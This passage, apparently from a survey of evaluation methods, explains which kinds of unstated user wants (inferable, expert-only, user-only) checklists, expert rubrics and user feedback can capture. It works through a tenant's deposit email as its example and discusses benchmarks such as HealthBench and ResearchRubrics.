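Unstated wants differ in who could have put them on the list, and this determines which methods can capture them. Much of the disagreement comes from treating these wants as if they were all the same kind.

| Who knows about the want | Example for the deposit email | What can reach it | What can still go wrong |
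|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone who reads the request carefully | The email is ready to send and cites no invented laws | Lists that a model writes from the request or from sample responses; comparisons during training; a catch-all item | The writer overlooks it, or the judge can't tell that it has been violated |
| Experts | The email mentions the legal deadline for returning deposits where the tenant lives | Expert-written lists; experts' explanations of failures; reference answers or documents | The expert works in the wrong field, or nobody can afford one |
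| Only this user | The landlord is the tenant's uncle, so the email mustn't sound like a threat | Asking the user, or having the user grade sample emails | The user doesn't think to mention it, or the checks misread the grades |

Checklists are most likely to capture unstated wants that anyone could infer. The suggestions in EvalGen show that a model can guess many of these from a prompt. If a list misses one, it is an oversight that more samples or better comparisons can often correct.

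For expert wants, what the writer knows matters more than how they write the list. Comparing two emails won't reveal the legal deadline unless one of them mentions it and the judge knows that it matters. ResearchRubrics groups inferable and expert wants together because a well-informed person would expect both. Its writers weren't necessarily specialists, so it probably tests the inferable ones better. In medicine, HealthBench's physicians can identify more of the expert wants. Ordinary users can also contribute criteria, and *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows* recommends collecting these while users look at outputs, when they tend to notice unclear writing, poor formatting and the wrong tone.

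The sceptic is right that a list someone else writes from the request can't include wants known only to the user. But the same objection applies to an overall score from a contractor, who doesn't know about the uncle either. A general list could at most reward the assistant for asking the tenant how formal the email should be, or for offering a second version in a friendlier tone. Even that would conflict with any item that required a single short email.
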